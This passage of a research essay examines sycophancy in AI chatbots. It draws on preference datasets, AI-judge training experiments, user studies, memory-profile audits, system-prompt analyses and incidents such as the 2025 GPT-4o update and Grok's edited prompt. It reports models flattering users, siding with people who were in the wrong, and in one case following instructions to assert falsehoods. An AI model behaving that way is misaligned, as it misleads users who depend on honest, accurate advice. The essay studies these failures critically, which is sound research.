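| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gaps were small, and many of the larger ones involved claims that deserved agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A model trained on such data could still learn to associate reward with agreement in general instead of with agreement that the facts support.

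For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the suspicion that people are poor judges of answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in their topics, instructions and models. The researchers did not train a model on any of these choices, so they could not measure how much sycophancy the gaps would cause.

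Their other training study replaced human raters with an AI judge. They selected 20 of 3,602 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading rules that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rules that stressed social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

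The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately under each set of rules. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points.

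Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so this is evidence about particular rules, not kindness in general. Such rules can do harm even if the model doesn't identify susceptible users. A rule that rewards validating people's views moves each answer toward the asker's view, which raises γ for everyone.

### How people judge agreeable answers

Experiments with people have found a clearer preference for agreement than the training data suggest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

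Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After real conversations, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Talking to the supportive chatbot left them about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

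In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants gave higher ratings overall, but they too preferred supportive replies, so a human adviser would face much the same pressure to win approval by being supportive. The preference did not vary significantly with any personal trait the researchers measured, which suggests that it is not confined to a small, easily recognized group.

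Cheng and colleagues compared support only with disapproval, so people may have disliked being criticized more than they enjoyed being supported. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also suggests this. In discussions of policy questions with 200 people, a chatbot told to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the same model without special instructions. Versions told to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. The accuracy instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so it may also have sounded colder.

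### Weak averages and strong preferences

Part of the difference between these experiments and the preference data comes from the choices people had. Cheng and colleagues offered a sharp contrast between support and criticism, whereas 70% of the Community Alignment comparisons involved two equally agreeable answers, so people who strongly liked agreement could not express that preference. The Chatbot Arena gap was large for mistaken moral claims, which resemble the conflicts in the experiments. This suggests that preferences in some situations are stronger than the overall averages.

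Averages could also hide strong preferences in some people. When the two Community Alignment answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time. Everyone might be nearly indifferent, or about half might always choose the more agreeable answer while the rest always choose the other. Both cases would have the same effect on a model that could not tell the two groups apart, but in the second case, a model that could tell them apart would learn to flatter about half of its users.

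Real preferences probably lie between these extremes. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people each tried three unlabeled chatbots and picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, and the rest picked a neutral one or one that challenged the user. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot more often said it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often valued its objectivity. Each person chose only once, so the split may reflect the problems people brought that day as much as their lasting preferences.

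In training, a user's temporary mood matters as much as a lasting preference if the model can detect it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred validating answers more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement, an attitude a model could detect from the user's words.

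## Evidence from real users and deployed products

Invented users express their beliefs more clearly than real people do, and researchers can program simulated raters to reward almost anything. Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer because companies keep most conversations, memories and system prompts private. Researchers have had to rely on chats shared by volunteers, leaked documents, and companies' occasional public explanations of why a product went wrong.

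### Advice after two weeks of conversation

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked students at US colleges to replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one provided for the study. It ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in a single long conversation. The researchers analyzed data from 38 students, who asked an average of 90 questions each on subjects including coursework, cooking, budgeting and stress.

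To test how this history affected advice, the researchers used ten posts from an online forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. ChatGPT rewrote each post as a situation any of the students might describe, ending with a question such as whether the user had been wrong. Five models answered in at most 75 words, first without context and then with three kinds of context: unrelated conversations about facts and writing, the student's own conversations, and a memory profile summarizing the student's conversations. A judge model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

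| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with unrelated conversations | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No increase reported | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | Not significant |
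| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No increase reported | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in 30% of answers without a profile and in roughly 75% with one. Suppose a user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini for their opinions, and the models answered independently. By a rough calculation, all three would side with the user about 8% of the time without memory and 46% of the time with it. Real models share errors, so both figures are probably too low.

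The changes in the table come from a regression, which Jain and colleagues ran separately for each model and kind of context:

$$y=\beta_1 C+\beta_2 CU+\beta_3 CM+\beta_4 CL+\beta_5 CML+\text{scenario}+\text{error}$$

Here y is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the model received the context. U measures how accurately the model could describe the student's personality, M is 1 for men, and L is 1 for liberals. The table gives β₁, which is strictly the effect on students who were neither men nor liberal, and only eight of the 38 were neither. The coefficients for gender, politics and personality were not significantly different from zero, so the effect may well be similar for everyone, but sizeable differences could fail to reach significance in a sample this small.

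The profile's effect does not seem to come simply from having more information about the student. The full conversations gave Gemini 2.5 Pro far more information, yet they raised sycophancy only slightly more than unrelated text did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may have mattered more than the profile's contents. They did not test that instruction with another student's profile, whereas the team at Meta did test mismatched profiles, so it is unclear whether the models were responding to each student or had become more agreeable toward everyone. Either way, they would disagree less with a mistaken user.

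The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase here, but a matching profile raised its rate by only about 2 points in Meta's experiment. Meta's probes tested whether the model would endorse doubtful claims, whereas these scenarios tested how it judged the user's conduct. A developer who found that memory did little harm in one kind of conversation could not assume the same for another. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, is more encouraging because neither form of personal context changed its rate significantly. Even without any context, however, it sided with users who were in the wrong in 41% of answers.

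The judge model also made mistakes. Its decisions matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers. Random mistakes would make the measured increases too small, but if the judge misclassified a warm, personal tone as approval, the profiles would appear more harmful than they were. For Llama 4 Scout, the researchers also had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations because those conversations made the model write gibberish.

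The students were all regular chatbot users, and the forum posts described other people's conflicts. The researchers also had to build the memory profiles themselves, because developer interfaces for commercial models do not include the companies' memory features. Commercial memory may select information more carefully than their method did. It can also build up over years, and Jain and colleagues expect a longer history to make models mirror users more strongly.

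### When a model can infer the user's politics

GPT 4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, students saw one answer written with their conversation history and one written without it, in random order, and rated how close each came to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

On average, the history made no significant difference, but answers matched a student's views more closely when the model could accurately guess the student's politics. The researchers had asked each model to make this guess, and students graded it from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each additional point of accuracy went with answers 0.20 points closer to the student's views from Claude and 0.12 points closer from GPT 4.1 Mini. A student whose politics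 the model described very accurately therefore received answers about 0.40 points closer to their views from Claude, and 0.24 points closer from GPT 4.1 Mini, than a student whose politics the model could not infer.

The answers given to these real users shifted modestly toward their views, even though the prompt asked only for a policy and didn't request agreement. No single policy was the right answer, so any harm would come from students not seeing opposing arguments.

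Students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Chance could explain much of this, because the study did not compare pairs of answers that both lacked the student's history.

### What ChatGPT saves about people

Whether memory in commercial products has similar effects depends partly on what it contains. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined data from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had used their legal right to get a copy of their records and then donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries about 65 of them. Only 4% of the entries followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT had created the rest without one.

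*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same proportion, over 95%, in data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for requests by keyword and may have missed some unusual wordings, but these would have to be very common to change the conclusion. Most users therefore shape the AI's memory of them mainly through what they happen to talk about.

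According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded desires, which include preferences and goals, while only 11% recorded beliefs, which include values and views of oneself. Some entries fell into more than one category. Desires therefore appeared in about 38% of all entries and beliefs in about 6%, or fewer than two belief entries per person with any memories.

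Saved entries therefore probably seldom resemble the notes in Bensal and colleagues' MIST test, which recorded a specific misconception about the next question. But a desire can also influence advice. If memory records that someone longs to leave their job, a model could use the note to take more care in explaining the risks of resigning, or to make resigning sound like a good idea. The counts don't measure which happens more often. They also exclude what ChatGPT retrieves directly from past chats, which may contain a user's mistaken beliefs in full.

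The entries usually stayed close to what users had said, though how close depends on the measure. Dash and colleagues measured how much of the entries' wording appeared in the user's context, which included older memories as well as the user's messages, and report that 84% of entries were directly grounded in it. The figure fell to 63% when they compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For instance, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana.

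An entry can be faithful to the user's words and still mislead. One entry recorded that a user found marijuana helped them slow down and avoid rushing through tasks. This may be an accurate account of their experience, but if they later ask whether marijuana is harming their work, the model starts with a note favoring one answer. The entry has the same form as a note that an antibiotic cured last winter's cough. The researchers compared entries with what users had written, not with ChatGPT's replies, so a high score does not mean that memory kept the assistant's objections. Losing such objections was one of the main reasons notes misled models in the tests by Bensal and colleagues.

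Health information seems especially likely to change when it is stored in memory. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded a passing mention of symptoms as a lasting diagnosis. Someone who once asked about feeling tired could then receive advice meant for a person with a chronic illness. These errors differ between users, but they do not follow users' beliefs and could either reassure or alarm them.

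These audits mostly describe the older saved list, which relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The newer summary of many conversations depends even less on requests and may contain patterns that no single saved entry did. Users can read and correct the summary, but only if they recognize the mistakes in it.

### What operators write in system prompts

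Differences between operators could offset some of these effects if each product's instructions made the model judge differently. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four public collections. A simple program sorted each block of text by its wording. It assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, such as how to search the web or edit a file, and 12% to formatting. Safety policy accounted for about 5%, and the assistant's identity or character for 3%.

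These percentages are rough. Companies published only 31 of the documents themselves. Outsiders leaked or reconstructed the rest, so some may be incomplete or altered. In a check of 48 blocks, the program sorted 35 correctly. Coding products also raise the average, since more than 80% of the text in their prompts concerned tools.

A small share of the words may still provide substantial guidance. For five Claude models, the researchers could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a longer leaked version. The last row of the table is only an estimate because it is the average length multiplied by the average share.

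| | Published prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share on tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Approximate words on safety policy | 1,060 | 1,800 |

Safety took up a much smaller share of the text in the leaked versions, but apparently more words. A short instruction can also have a large effect. The accuracy prompt in the *FIGS* experiment made every model less sycophantic, and an operator could state the same priority in one sentence among thousands about tools.

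The general stance that one coder assigned to each prompt is a better clue to differences in judgment. Of 155 prompts for chat assistants, 152 stressed either caution or truth-seeking, while every coding prompt was purely practical. Only 15 prompts in the collection emphasized truth-seeking, so at least 137 of the chat prompts emphasized caution. Chat products in this collection therefore seem to push their models in broadly the same direction. However, the labels do not separate caution about dangerous requests from willingness to tell users they are mistaken.

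The collection suggests that operators write mainly about what a product should do and leave much of its judgment to the underlying model. This inference is tentative because it rests on the wording of the prompts. Patsakis and colleagues did not run them on a model, and they say the prompts' effect on deployed products remains an open question. Many of the prompts were also written for different models. The researchers' categories do not single out health, legal or financial products, so an online pharmacy's instructions could be quite unusual. The study has no figure comparable to the wide range of prescribing rates among telemedicine doctors.

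The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's safety report on the two models, offers limited evidence that real instructions can affect judgment. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, improved responses to harmful requests. But Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert falsehoods, if the falsehoods seemed fairly harmless.

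### One update for everyone using ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

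According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably contributed because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. Pressure for approval changed a single set of weights, much as we would expect from the training experiments.

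The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, the weights and the operator's instructions both moved the model in the same direction for people with very different beliefs.

OpenAI was more tentative about memory, saying it had seen cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that this happened broadly. According to *Dreaming*, ChatGPT also gained the ability that same month to draw on past conversations beyond its list of saved memories. Neither account measures how much this change affected the update, so the case does not show that personalization caused the problem. Users who turned memory off would still have been talking to the updated model.

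Answers could still have looked different from one another after the update. The model could have told both a person planning to quit a job and a person planning to stay that their choice was brave. In the theory section's terms, the update increased γ, the pull of each user's belief on the answer, for all users at once. Asking again would have drawn another answer from the same updated model. Users who realized they needed disagreement had a better chance of getting it by switching to another company's model.

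Doctors in a town can also become more lenient, for instance when patients begin to rate them online, but they would rarely all do so in the same weekend. However, OpenAI could reverse its mistake just as quickly, while the training program in urgent-care centers had only a small and uncertain effect on prescribing. Central control spreads a shared error faster, but it can also make it easier to correct once someone notices.

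OpenAI's checks before release had failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. The users in the trial were unlikely to flag the problem, since people often rate agreement highly.

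OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release. In its first response to the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it was introducing more personalization to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. Such control would mainly protect people who already want to be challenged.

### One edited prompt in Grok

A system prompt can produce a shared error without any change to the weights. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. In an explanation quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

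Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a harmful instruction, but only after it is in use, unless xAI publishes changes before making them.

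The instruction behind Grok's error pushed answers toward one subject whatever the user believed. This had little to do with sycophancy, so it added to the shared error and not to γ. The instruction came from a system prompt, which might otherwise make products on the same weights usefully different. Another product using Grok's weights with its own prompt would not have received it, but on X one edit could affect every reply from the bot.

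The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. These explanations come from xAI and do not establish who made the changes or why. But they do show that a few words from one person can alter the answers of an entire product, whereas independent doctors would each judge for themselves whether to follow a directive.

### Sycophancy tests before release

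Since the GPT-4o incident, developers have used their system cards to report progress on sycophancy. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI claims significant advances in minimizing it. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* had a similar drawback. If developers measure only how often a model agrees with users, they could mistake a harsher model for a better adviser.

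More recent cards give little prominence to the combination of sycophancy and user memory. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card includes political even-handedness, mental health, misleading users and character traits, but no heading mentions sycophancy or memory. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) highlights seven points, mainly about cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and monitoring the model's behavior, and none concerns sycophancy. The companies may still have tested the combination, since a summary can omit results and a broader evaluation of behavior might include them.

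OpenAI does describe one test of GPT-6 Astra's responses to possible signs of self-harm or violence that used a safeguard combining safety signals across a user's chats. History can therefore help a model recognize danger that no single message reveals. The same method could test whether a model gives in to users more often when its input contains a real user's memory, but it would have to look for different signals, because a safeguard against violence would not detect a mistaken belief about an antibiotic.

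OpenAI's published goals for memory do not include this either. *Dreaming* lists three: carrying useful information into new conversations, following preferences and constraints, and keeping facts up to date. In one of its examples, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian dishes. A model could meet all three goals and still let a preference influence a factual answer. Outside researchers have begun to test for this, including Bensal and colleagues with MIST and *PersistBench* (2026), which checks whether stored beliefs or personal attributes sway answers that should be independent of them. Companies could run such tests on their own memory systems, which outside researchers cannot fully reproduce.
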